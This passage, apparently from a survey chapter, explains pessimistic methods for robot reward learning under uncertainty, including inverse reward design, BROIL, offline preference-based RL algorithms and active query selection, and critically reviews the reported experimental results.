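Lowering λ to 0.7 would get the arm wiping again, but the penalty might then be too small to cover the error. At the λ of 3.8 calculated above, the arm would reject any behaviour whose standard deviation is more than about a quarter of its lead over resting. Adjusting λ to satisfy either the third or the fourth premise therefore makes the other harder to satisfy, and only better data can satisfy both.

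*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a choice between two slot-machine arms. The recorded data contain only the first arm, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's disagreement is about ten times as large for the second arm as for the first, so a large enough penalty on disagreement makes the algorithm always choose the first arm, even when the second pays better.

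They compare this with a policy trained for the average case over all the models in the ensemble, with no penalty. This policy tries the second arm a few times and then sticks with whichever arm gives more reward. It does slightly worse than the pessimistic policy when the second arm is bad and much better when that arm is good. But it needs to see real rewards after training. A robot whose reward comes from human judgement usually gets no such signal once deployed, and even one try of the unknown option may break something.

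Unfamiliar behaviour can also be excellent. A pessimistic rule would have discarded the Breakout policy that outscored every recording, because that policy got Bayesian REX's lowest cautious estimate. The formulas cannot distinguish promising new behaviour from dangerous new behaviour, so the remedy is to add labelled examples of good behaviour.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied pessimism to rewards that a designer writes by hand. A designer usually tests a reward in a training environment and keeps it if the robot behaves well there. The reward is then good evidence of what the designer wants in that environment, but it gives almost no evidence of what the designer wants when the robot meets things the environment did not contain.

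Their method treats the written reward as an observation. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour with high true value in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(b × true value of the resulting behaviour)

The number b measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over true rewards. Calculating it exactly would require a plan for every reward the designer might have written, so the method either samples some of those rewards or treats the behaviour in training as demonstrations. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, notes that the true reward need not be one the designer could have written.

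The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid with dirt, grass and a target. The designer wants the robot to reach the target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contain 5% lava, which the designer did not foresee. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the posterior contains rewards that penalise lava heavily as well as rewards that ignore it. The robot samples rewards from the posterior and plans for the worst case, so it goes around the lava, while a robot that takes the written reward literally drives through it.

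A second version imitates reward hacking. Two sensors always give matching terrain readings in training, but in the test one reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. The written reward could have relied on either sensor and fit the training behaviour equally well, so the pessimistic robot goes to the cell that both sensors identify as the target.

These versions give the robot a feature for each kind of terrain. In a harder version, the robot gets only 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain. The designer fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, so the reward is learned. The pessimistic robot still mostly avoided lava. It did worse when the designer first trained a terrain classifier and defined the reward on the classifier's output. That output is not a linear function of the 50 numbers, so the method had to both find a linear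 reward that matched the resulting behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward was.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. The method also needs the set of possible rewards to include something close to the true one. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no linear reward would fit.

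They compared two ways of applying the worst case. One finds the sampled reward that is worst for the whole path, while the other takes the worst reward separately at each step. The second is more pessimistic, because it can combine the worst parts of different rewards. It was also much more robust, probably because a different sample can penalise each dangerous kind of terrain, whereas the whole-path version needs a single sample that penalises them all.

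### Pessimism relative to a reference

Preferences fix each model's reward only up to a constant, so the engineer has to centre the rewards before comparing them. This means choosing which behaviour counts as zero, and that choice can change what the robot does.

The three models with different constants in the earlier table, for example, score jabbing at +0.3, −0.5 and −0.1 relative to wiping. If wiping is the reference, it scores 0 under every model and jabbing's minimum is −0.5, so the robot wipes. If jabbing is the reference, it scores 0 and wiping scores −0.3, +0.5 and +0.1. Wiping's minimum is −0.3, so the robot jabs, even though two of the three models score wiping higher. In this set-up, the robot chooses an alternative to the reference only if every model scores it higher.

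*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* explains that theory needs a reference too, because comparisons limit the uncertainty about the difference in reward between two trajectories but not about the reward of one trajectory alone. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves a related result for rewards inferred from demonstrations. With the dynamics and discount factor fixed, all rewards that explain the demonstrator's behaviour equally well give the same difference in value between any two policies.

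The pessimistic objective therefore becomes

choose π to maximise the minimum over r of [J_r(π) − J_r(π_ref)]

where π_ref is the reference policy and the minimum runs over all the plausible rewards. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the general method in this form.

If the true reward is among the plausible ones, this objective guarantees that the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference. The reference scores 0 against itself under every reward, so the best policy's worst-case score cannot be below 0. This guarantee is useful when the reference is a skilled demonstrator, but not when it is a motionless arm.

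Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references. The first fixes the value of the starting state at 0, which brings back the do-nothing problem because the robot stays where it is when it is very uncertain. The second is the average behaviour in training, and the third is a summary of all the available paths. The second worked best in Lavaland, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps.

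### BROIL and PG-BROIL

Planning for the worst case suits some robots better than others. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) contrast a self-driving car that meets an unknown object in the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should treat the object as a hazard, but the vacuum cleaner can safely carry on. Even the car can be too cautious, for example if it never merges onto a busy motorway.

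Their method, BROIL, lets the designer choose a point between the average and the worst case:

maximise w × E[ψ] + (1 − w) × CVaR[ψ]

Here ψ is either the policy's return or its return minus the demonstrator's, and w lies between 0 and 1. The average and the CVaR are both computed over reward functions sampled from a posterior, and each sample gives one return for the whole policy. This differs from lowering the reward at each step. If one model overrates the start of a task and another overrates the end, the errors can partly cancel in the total.

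For tasks with a limited number of states and known dynamics, BROIL finds the best policy by *linear programming*, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. It can solve tasks with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

In one test, a factory must decide when to replace expensive machine parts. Not replacing them is cheap on average but occasionally very costly, and the risk grows as a machine ages. BROIL never replaces parts when w = 1, but when w = 0 it sometimes replaces them in the two middle stages of ageing and always does in the last. Intermediate values of w slightly lower the average return and greatly improve the return in the worst 1% of cases.

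Another test shows the effect of measuring returns against a reference. A robot sees one demonstration that crosses only white cells on the way to an exit, then has to plan from a corner where the shortest route crosses red ones. With w = 0 and absolute returns, BROIL takes a short cut through a red cell, because white cells may carry a penalty too and the longer route crosses more of them. With the same posterior and degree of caution, but returns measured against the demonstrator's, it avoids red cells entirely.

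*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous movements and unknown dynamics. Its algorithm, PG-BROIL, repeatedly runs the current policy, scores the same recordings under every sampled reward function, and gives extra weight in the next update to the reward functions under which the policy does worst. The extra scoring adds computation but no robot trials.

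In a simulated navigation task, crossing a grey area gives an average bonus of 5, with a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. The robot goes straight across when w is high and around when w is low. At w = 0, training became unstable, and the policy did worse than the w = 0.2 policy both on average and in the worst cases. Replacing CVaR with the soft minimum, which is smooth everywhere, gave similar results.

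Two further tests used rewards learned from preferences. In TrashBot, a robot must collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border, and it learns from three pairs of recordings. In Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm learns from five pairs that never show it entering a certain region. That region then sometimes lies between the arm and its target. The table gives averages per episode.

| Method | TrashBot: items collected | TrashBot: steps in grey border | Reacher: steps in unknown region | Reacher: steps at target |
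|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| Maximising the best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Maximising the mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

In TrashBot, the best-fitting reward gave a small bonus for being in the white area where the rubbish lies, and the policy apparently stayed there to collect it. Many other plausible rewards penalised being in the white area, so PG-BROIL could not score well by staying there and had to pick up rubbish. In Reacher, the weight on the unknown region ranged from −1 to +1 across the samples. The mean weight was positive, so a policy trained on the mean reward entered the region.

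These tests suit pessimism well because the rewards used only two or three yes-or-no features, one of which marked the dangerous area, and good behaviour rarely required entering it. For TrashBot, Javed and colleagues also report results only for the best value of w. The Reacher results come from three training runs and vary so much between episodes that PG-BROIL's small lead over the mean reward at the target means little.

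### Staying close to known behaviour

Engineers can also limit exploitation by keeping the policy close to a known one, such as a policy that copies demonstrations. The usual method, which Coste and colleagues describe for language models, subtracts a penalty based on how much likelier an action has become:

reward − c × log(probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy)

The closeness penalty for an action that has become ten times more likely is 2.3c, regardless of the reward models' outputs. Suppose the demonstrators wipe slowly, and plenty of labels show that people prefer fast wiping. The closeness penalty still holds the arm back, while a pessimistic penalty on disagreement lets it speed up. If the demonstrators sometimes scrub with the edge of the sponge and nobody has labelled this, the disagreement penalty discourages it even though the closeness penalty allows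 it.

Using a demonstrator as the reference for pessimism may look like another way of staying close, but it has a different effect. With a reward that is a weighted sum of features, Javed and colleagues write the policy's advantage over the demonstrator as

Σ weight × (policy's use of the feature − demonstrator's use)

If the robot and the demonstrator use a feature equally often, its weight doesn't affect the comparison between them, however uncertain that weight is. This favors copying the demonstrator where the weights are uncertain, but the robot can do better than the demonstrator where they are well known.

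A closeness penalty limits how far a policy can move towards a behaviour that every reward model overrates, because it does not depend on the models being right or on their disagreeing when they are wrong. However, it limits real improvements just as much.

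## Pessimism when a robot learns only from recorded data

Nobody can correct the reward during offline training, so offline algorithms usually keep the policy close to the recordings, and some researchers also add pessimism about the learned reward. Much of the theory of pessimism concerns this setting. Offline experiments are hard to interpret, though, because a policy that stays close to good recordings can do well even when the learned reward is wrong.

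### From recorded clips to a policy

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, describe the usual method as reward learning followed by policy learning. In practice it takes four steps:

1. Cut the recordings into short clips, choose some pairs, and ask people which clip in each pair is better.
2. Fit a reward model, or an ensemble, to the answers.
3. Use it to score every step of every recording, including the many that nobody compared.
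4. Train a policy on the scored recordings with an ordinary offline algorithm.

The third step relies heavily on extrapolation. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robot arms on 1,000 recordings per task, with answers to only ten questions about pairs of 50-step clips, which contain at most 2% of the recorded steps. The reward model has to predict rewards for the rest, and policy training then treats those predictions as if they were labels.

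Many of the experiments below use *implicit Q-learning* (IQL) for the fourth step. IQL estimates the value of the recorded actions only, so it never has to score an action outside the data. It then trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that look better than usual for their state. This limits exploitation even if the reward has no penalty.

An ensemble can also help before policy training begins. Liu and colleagues fit a dynamics model, use it to generate new pairs of clips, and label the pairs with the reward models. They keep only the pairs on which the reward models are confident and agree. This supplements a small set of human labels, but an error that all the reward models share passes the filter and becomes training data.

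### Reward, dynamics and value

To estimate the value of an action, offline algorithms typically add the reward to the discounted value of the next state:

value of action a in state s = r̂(s,a) + γV(s′)

The result can be too high because the reward r̂ is too high, because the predicted next state s′ is wrong, or because the value V of that state is too high. Pessimism can address any of these errors.

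The engineer subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the reward before policy training starts. *MOPO* instead deals with uncertainty about the next state. It trains several models of the dynamics, uses them to generate short imaginary runs, and lowers the reward wherever the predicted next state is uncertain. This discourages plans that work only because the model is wrong, such as pushing the sponge through the rim of the plate. It does not correct for errors in the recorded rewards.

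To be pessimistic about value, the engineer trains several value networks and uses their lowest estimate. This is the broadest of the three checks because the estimates can differ over anything that happens later in the task. But if all the networks train on the same learned reward, errors in that reward don't make their estimates differ. For example, if the reward for waving is 1 point per step too high, the value of waving forever is 100 points too high at γ = 0.99, and every network learns the same inflated value. Detecting reward errors this way requires a separate reward model for each value network.

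### Planning for every reward that fits the labels

The basic guarantee for pessimism assumes a known limit on the reward's error. Theorists derive such a limit from the labels.

Suppose a robot can wipe slowly, wipe quickly or jab, and slow wiping is truly 1 point better than either alternative. People have compared slow wiping with fast wiping 1,000 times, but with jabbing only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that one comparison has a 27% chance of favouring jabbing. If it does, the labels don't limit how far the best-fitting reward can put jabbing above slow wiping, so the robot learns to jab, and more comparisons of slow with fast wiping would not correct this.

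A pessimistic planner instead plans for the worst reward in a *confidence set*, which contains all the rewards that fit the labels nearly as well as the best fit. Suppose the set includes every reward whose loss is at most 3 above the minimum. The 1,000 comparisons then fix the gap between slow and fast wiping to within about 0.17 points, but the single comparison still allows jabbing to be almost 3 points worse than slow wiping. Because jabbing could be that much worse, the robot wipes slowly.

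Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that this problem can occur in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. In their counterexample, a policy that maximises the best-fitting reward falls short of the best policy by a fixed amount on average, however many comparisons people make. A pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate, provided that the comparisons cover good behaviour. The analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the dynamics are known.

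*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhan and colleagues, extended the idea to general classes of reward functions and unknown dynamics. The method measures a policy's worst-case performance relative to the policy that collected the data. Its guarantee compares the learned policy with the best policy and requires strong coverage. There must be a finite number C such that no complete trajectory is more than C times as likely under the best policy as under the policy that collected the data.

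C is about 194 if the recorded policy picks the best action 90% of the time at each of 50 steps, and about 10¹⁵ if it does so half the time. The number of comparisons in the guarantee grows with C².

Ordinary offline reinforcement learning needs only each step of good behaviour to appear somewhere in the data, because it can combine the start of one recording with the end of another. Comparisons of whole trajectories do not always allow this. Suppose half the recordings grasp the sponge slowly and wipe quickly, and the other half grasp quickly and wipe slowly. People like both equally. A reward that gives 1 point for each slow stage fits these preferences, and so does one that gives 1 point for each fast stage. The best policy is slow throughout under the first reward and fast throughout under the second. More comparisons between these recordings cannot show which is right, but a numerical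 reward for each stage would.

Short clips reduce the problem because people can compare grasping and wiping separately. But any reward fitted to clip totals still has some of the same ambiguity within each clip.

### Turning the worst case into a game

Searching a confidence set is difficult in practice. Kang and Oh (2025) point out in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that when the dynamics are unknown, Zhan and colleagues' method requires three nested optimisations, over policies, rewards and dynamics. Solving these is intractable with neural networks.

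Their algorithm, APPO, replaces the search with a game. One player chooses a policy π to maximise its advantage over the data-collecting policy μ. The other chooses a reward r to minimise

J_r(π) − J_r(μ) + c × D(r, r̂)

where r̂ is the best-fitting reward and D measures how far r departs from it. For each recorded pair of trajectories A and B, D takes

|[R(A) − R(B)] − [R̂(A) − R̂(B)]|

and averages over the pairs. R and R̂ are the trajectories' total rewards under r and r̂. Only differences appear, so the additive constant cancels for trajectories of equal length.

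The second player incurs little penalty for lowering the reward for behaviour outside the recordings, because D covers only recorded trajectories, but a large one for changing the ranking of recorded behaviour. Under D, r̂ counts as equally reliable on all recordings, labelled or not, so the game is more pessimistic about new behaviour than about unlabelled recordings.

Evaluating J_r(π) normally requires running the policy. APPO avoids this by having the second player choose a value function, which determines the reward as the value of an action minus the value of the next state. In the practical version, this lowers the value of actions the policy would take relative to those in the recordings, so the same update applies both reward pessimism and value pessimism, without a reward ensemble.

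Kang and Oh prove a guarantee under the same kind of trajectory coverage. Halving the permitted loss takes about four times as many comparisons, as in Zhan and colleagues' method, and up to about sixteen times as many unlabelled recordings, compared with four times in theirs. Kang and Oh accept this larger data requirement to get an algorithm that people can run.

In tests on eight simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with 500 and then 1,000 comparisons, APPO succeeded in 55% of attempts on average, against 50% for IQL trained on a plain learned reward. Each method did better in eight of the 16 tests. APPO raised success on one button-pressing task from under 1% to over 60%, but with 500 comparisons it lowered success on sweeping from 87% to 27%.

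These numbers do not isolate the effect of pessimism about the reward, because APPO also replaces IQL with a different way of training the policy. On two tasks APPO beat IQL trained on the true reward, which correcting reward errors alone can't explain.

### Penalising rewards on unlabelled recordings

A simpler approach subtracts the ensemble's disagreement from the reward and leaves the offline algorithm unchanged. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call their version Provable Data Sharing (PDS). They developed it for a collection in which some recordings have numerical rewards and many have none. Ten models learn from the labelled part and score the rest as

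max(μ − kσ, 0)

With k = 0, the reward is the ensemble's mean, with any negative value raised to zero. Nearly every unlabelled step gets zero reward if k is very large. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that giving unlabelled data zero reward was surprisingly effective in simulated locomotion, navigation and manipulation.

PDS avoids tuning k for each task by starting from the lowest of the ten scores instead of the mean and setting k to 25 times the relative drop in average predicted reward from the labelled to the unlabelled data. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.9, k is 2.5. If the unlabelled average is at least as high as the labelled one, k is zero and the reward is just the lowest score. This rule is a questionable safeguard against exploitation, because inflated scores on the unlabelled data reduce the penalty.

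The theory behind PDS assumes that rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. It attributes loss to two sources, uncertainty about the reward and uncertainty about the dynamics. Unlabelled recordings reduce uncertainty about the dynamics, but only more or better labels reduce the loss due to uncertainty about the reward.

On four Meta-World tasks, PDS scored 119 on average, compared with 106 for a plain learned reward, 57 for zero rewards on the unlabelled data and 113 for the true rewards. Most of its lead over the plain learned reward came from the drawer-opening task, where PDS scored 154 and the plain reward scored 103.

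Hu and colleagues also compared PDS with the mean of an equally large ensemble on simulated walking and hopping robots. This test is more useful because averaging alone reduces errors. In each row below, the labelled and unlabelled data differ greatly in quality.

| Robot | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Ensemble without penalty | PDS in this test | PDS in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
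| Walker | Expert | Random | 18.9 | 77.6 | 39.5 |
| Walker | Random | Expert | 91.4 | 105.1 | 101.4 |
| Hopper | Expert | Random | 39.4 | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Hopper | Random | Expert | 78.4 | 93.8 | 92.3 |

PDS has the highest score in every row, but its scores differ between two experiments with the same description. Using its scores from the main results reduces its lead on the first hopper test from 22 points to 3.

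Using the true reward gave poor results in these tests. On the hopper, with expert labelled data and random unlabelled data, it scored 18, while giving the unlabelled data zero reward scored 53. The true reward has no errors to remove, so error removal cannot explain why zero reward did better. Zero rewards discourage the robot from copying the random recordings, which helps here whether or not the reward model overrates them. Part of PDS's gain may come from the same effect.

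### Lowering the discount factor

*OPRIDE* applies pessimism to values instead of rewards. It trains two reward models and a value function on each. In each training batch, it finds the 30% of recorded actions on which the value estimates vary most and lowers the discount factor for those actions from 0.99 to 0.7.

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 10. Its value is normally 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, but with the lower discount factor it is 8. The action's reward still counts in full, but the value of the next state counts for about 30% less. Lowering the discount factor suits long tasks, where small reward errors add up over many steps.

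The rule is pessimistic only if the next state's value is positive. If that value were −10, the same change would raise the estimate from −8.9 to −6. *OPRIDE* assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which avoids the problem in its theory. A reward fitted to comparisons includes an arbitrary added constant, so an engineer has to shift the reward to be positive before using this rule.

*OPRIDE* also has a new way of choosing questions. It looks for pairs of clips on which the value functions disagree, whereas OPRL, the earlier method by Shin and colleagues, looks for disagreement between the reward models. Suppose one value function gives two clips values of 10 and 7, and the other gives them 4 and 6. The first clip is 3 higher under one function and 2 lower under the other, so the pair's score is the difference, 5. The algorithm asks about the pair with the highest score.

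Yang and colleagues explain the advantage with an example of two actions that both lead to a dead end. The immediate rewards of these actions may be very uncertain, so a method based on reward disagreement would select a question about which is better. The answer is useless if a good policy would take neither. Value estimates include what happens after an action, so using them to select questions favours choices that matter for the policy.

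With ten questions per task, *OPRIDE* has a reported average score of 65.3 on ten Meta-World tasks, although the ten individual scores average 67.3. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance. Preference Transformer, a reward model that reads whole clips, scored 31.4 when combined with IQL, and adding PDS lowered that to 25.0. OPRL scored 30.4.

A single task accounts for the whole drop, so the drop is weak evidence that reward penalties do harm. PDS cut the score from 74.8 to 3.4 when the arm had to push an object around a wall, but it slightly raised the average on the other nine tasks, from 26.6 to 27.5. Across all 24 Meta-World tasks that Yang and colleagues report, the average is 35.6 without PDS, 33.4 with it, and 61.3 for *OPRIDE*.

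The gap between *OPRIDE* and PDS also reflects better questions. A separate comparison on seven tasks helps to separate the two effects.

| Choice of questions | Pessimism | Bin picking | Peg insertion | Sweeping | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None beyond IQL | 31.9 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 45.8 |
| Random | PDS | 53.4 | 12.4 | 8.0 | 46.6 |
| Random | Lower discount factor | 71.9 | 13.8 | 28.7 | 58.1 |
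| Reward disagreement | Lower discount factor | 78.5 | 9.7 | 18.2 | 56.8 |
| Value disagreement | Lower discount factor | 93.3 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 83.5 |

With random questions, PDS adds less than a point and the discount rule adds about 12. Choosing questions by value disagreement adds another 25 points, so most of the improvement comes from better labels. Choosing them by reward disagreement does no better than choosing at random. Yang and colleagues did not test questions chosen by value disagreement without the discount rule, so the table does not show how much pessimism matters when the questions are well chosen.

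They also directly compare penalising the reward with lowering the discount factor. The discount rule scores much higher, but it uses the better questions, while the scores for the penalised reward are identical to those for PDS with random questions. The fair comparison is the 12-point gap in the table.

The discount rule needs tuning. Averaged over four tasks, the full method scores 84.7 with a lowered discount factor of 0.7, but 78.3 with 0.6 and 76.8 with 0.8. Applying the lower factor to 20% of actions instead of 30% gives 77.0, and applying it to 40% gives 78.6. The other settings still score well, but the published results use the best one, and somebody training a real robot would have to find it without a simulator's true reward. Lowering the discount factor gradually as variance rises works about as well as using a fixed threshold.

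More questions help on some tasks. Going from 10 to 20 questions raised the score from 50 to 76 for hammering and from 51 to 77 for pushing, but the score for pushing a coffee cup stayed between 55 and 60 even with 100 questions. Increasing the ensemble from two to ten models added only about 0.1 to 0.3 hours to runs of roughly an hour, because the reward models share a backbone.

The advantage was smaller on simulated maze navigation, where *OPRIDE* averaged 56.8, PDS 51.7 and the plain learned reward 50.4. To test the methods with real human labels and camera-like input, Yang and colleagues also recruited 15 people to compare clips from five Atari games. *OPRIDE* came first in every game, while PDS did slightly worse than the plain reward in four of the five. None of these experiments used a physical robot.

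### Good results from wrong rewards

All these experiments share a possible confound. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline algorithms on rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the true reward. The resulting policies still did well on many standard datasets.

Their explanation is that pessimism gives the policy an incentive to stay close to the recorded data. Suppose every recording shows a competent arm wiping a plate, and the reward is zero everywhere. The algorithm treats actions outside the recordings as risky and avoids them, so every remaining option is some form of competent wiping. Even a reward that scores waving too highly does no harm if no recording contains waving. The policy's success is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right.

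Yang and colleagues tested the same three false rewards on their own data. The table also includes their scores on the same tasks for a plain learned reward and for PDS, each using ten questions.

| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated true reward | Learned reward | Learned reward with PDS | *OPRIDE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 59.1 |
| Push around wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 74.8 | 3.4 | 102.2 |
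| Push coffee cup | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 59.4 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 32.6 | 50.3 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 26.6 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 51.3 | 41.5 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 78.5 |
| Average | 36.7 | 36.2 | 17.8 | 26.9 | 13.7 | 60.2 |

On pushing, *OPRIDE* barely beats a reward that contains no information, so its score of 59.1 isn't evidence that the learned reward is good. On sweeping, it scores 78.5 against 29.0 for the uninformative reward, so the learned reward clearly helps. Yang and colleagues say their method leads because their data is harder. Only 5% of their recordings come from a noisy version of a competent scripted policy, and the other 95% come from a variant that takes random actions 80% of the time. In the corresponding data of Li and colleagues, all the recordings come from the noisy version.

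The zero-reward score for pushing is doubtful. With zero reward, IQL weights all recorded actions equally, so it should copy the data. But Yang and colleagues elsewhere report a score of 1.2 for copying the data on this task. For hammering, they report 13.2 for copying the data, while zero reward scored 38.1. The runs presumably differed in some other way.

If the averages are roughly right, a reward learned from ten random comparisons was worse than no reward at all, and PDS made the results even worse. This is surprising because a strong enough penalty with a floor at zero should reduce the learned reward to zero everywhere. One possible reason is that preference-based rewards, unlike numerical ones, have an arbitrary zero, so a floor at zero doesn't make sense for them. If the scores sit well above zero, the floor never applies, and a large penalty mainly rewards behaviour for resembling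 the labelled clips. Of the 20 clips in ten random pairs, on average only one comes from the better recordings. The penalty would then steer the policy towards bad behaviour on which the models' predictions agree, contrary to the premise that good behaviour lies where disagreement is low.

The confound makes it hard to credit reward pessimism for good offline results. A convincing test would use data on which false rewards fail, and would add the penalty without changing the questions or the offline algorithm. Kang and Oh meet the first condition, because random and constant rewards fail on their Meta-World data, but they change the offline algorithm. The comparison of PDS with random questions changes only the penalty, which adds less than a point on average. Hu and colleagues' test against an equally large ensemble shows a much larger benefit, but in settings where even the true reward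 can do worse than zero.

Keeping a policy close to the data may be enough protection when the recordings are good. It gives much less protection when the recordings contain the failure that the reward overrates. If some of them show the arm waving above the plate, the policy can learn to wave while staying close to the data.

### Pessimistic values on real robots

In *ALOE*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use pessimism about values on physical two-armed robots. The policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It packs phones into boxes, folds T-shirts, sorts products, and places phone accessories in their slots.

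Training is only partly offline. The robot attempts the task while a person watches, takes over when it makes a mistake, and stops it if it is about to damage something. Before the next round of trials, the algorithm trains on all the data collected so far, including old attempts and human corrections. Much of this training resembles the offline problem, because the current policy may favour actions that the stored data barely cover.

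Several value estimators, or *critics*, score sequences of 50 actions, and the algorithm uses the lowest score. It then trains the policy to copy stored actions, giving more weight to those that score above the current policy's average. The low estimate therefore affects how much the policy learns from each stored action, and the policy never trains directly on actions outside the recorded data.

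To test the pessimistic part, the researchers gave the sorting robot objects that it had not seen in training.

| Value used | Success on unseen objects |
|---|---|
| Mean of two critics | 45% |
| One critic | 60% |
| Lower of two critics | 70% |
| Lowest of four critics | 75% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The 25-point gap between the mean and the minimum of two critics is probably real. The gaps between one, two and four critics are small enough to be chance, though averaging two critics oddly did worse than using one. The table supports taking the minimum rather than the mean, but is weaker evidence that a pessimistic ensemble beats a single critic.

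The complete method succeeded in 80% of attempts at phone packing, 59% at folding, 87% at sorting and 95% at placing accessories, compared with 65%, 52%, 80% and 80% for a method that learns the value of states instead of actions. These gains come from the whole design, not only from pessimism. Average success fell when the researchers removed the scoring of individual actions and the use of the current policy's own actions in value estimates, neither of which concerns pessimism.

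The reward here is also simpler than a model fitted to preferences. Each step subtracts 1 point until the robot succeeds, and a failure such as dropping the phone brings a large penalty. The labels for success and failure reflect how each attempt turned out. The critics can still misjudge which actions lead to success, and taking their lowest estimate helps with that. But if the labels counted a half-closed lid as a success, every critic would learn to value it, and the lowest estimate would be too high as well.

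## Using disagreement to choose questions and to explore

Pessimism keeps a policy away from behaviour that the labels don't cover, but it doesn't supply the missing labels. If people are still available during training, they can label that behaviour. An *active query* is a question that an algorithm chooses because the answer should be informative, and algorithms often choose these questions using ensemble disagreement. Some methods also add disagreement to the reward, so that the robot explores behaviour that nobody has labelled.

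### Choosing a pair to ask about

*Query by committee* treats the reward models as a committee and queries the pair of clips for which the models' predicted preference probabilities have the highest variance.

A simpler rule uses only the models' average prediction and picks the pair for which it is closest to 50%. A third rule picks the pair with the highest information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about which model is right. Information gain equals H(average p) minus the average of H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. H(p) is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1.

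The three rules can choose three different questions. Suppose four models predict the chance that a person prefers the first clip in each of these pairs.

| Pair | Four predictions | H(average p) | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast wipe or slow wipe | 0.48, 0.49, 0.51, 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| Edge-scrubbing or wiping | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.076 | 0.24 |
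| Waving or wiping | 0.60, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.065 | 0.32 |

The rule based on the average prediction selects the question about the two wipes, which is wasted because all the models already predict a near tie. Query by committee selects the question about edge-scrubbing. Information gain selects the question about waving, because three models predict the answer with near certainty and one answer could nearly refute them. If all four models were equally credible beforehand and the person preferred waving, the fourth model would end up with 95% of the credibility.

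Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe their rule as looking for pairs on which each model is confident but the models contradict one another. Their formula is the information gain, whose first term is large and second term is small for such pairs.

In one study, a robot arm learns from people who guide it through a task, push it to correct a movement, or choose between two movements it performs. Three reward models learn from all this feedback, and the arm plans a movement that maximises their average score, with no penalty for disagreement. Disagreement between the models affects only which two movements the arm shows people. In simulated tests, the arm had to carry coffee close to a table or avoid passing over a laptop. After six interactions, combining the three kinds of feedback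 gave better movements than using one or two of them. The combination also matched a method that was given the relevant task features in advance.

Query by committee and information gain can both miss an error that all the models share. If every model gives waving a 90% chance of beating wiping, the variance and the information gain are both zero, so neither rule selects that comparison.

### Labels during training on simulated robots

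Christiano and colleagues used query by committee with an ensemble of three models. Their algorithm trained the policy, collected comparisons and refitted the reward at the same time, so the questions always included recent behaviour. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people usually answered in three to five seconds.

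On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons generated from the true reward, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way. People also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, a task without a ready-made reward.

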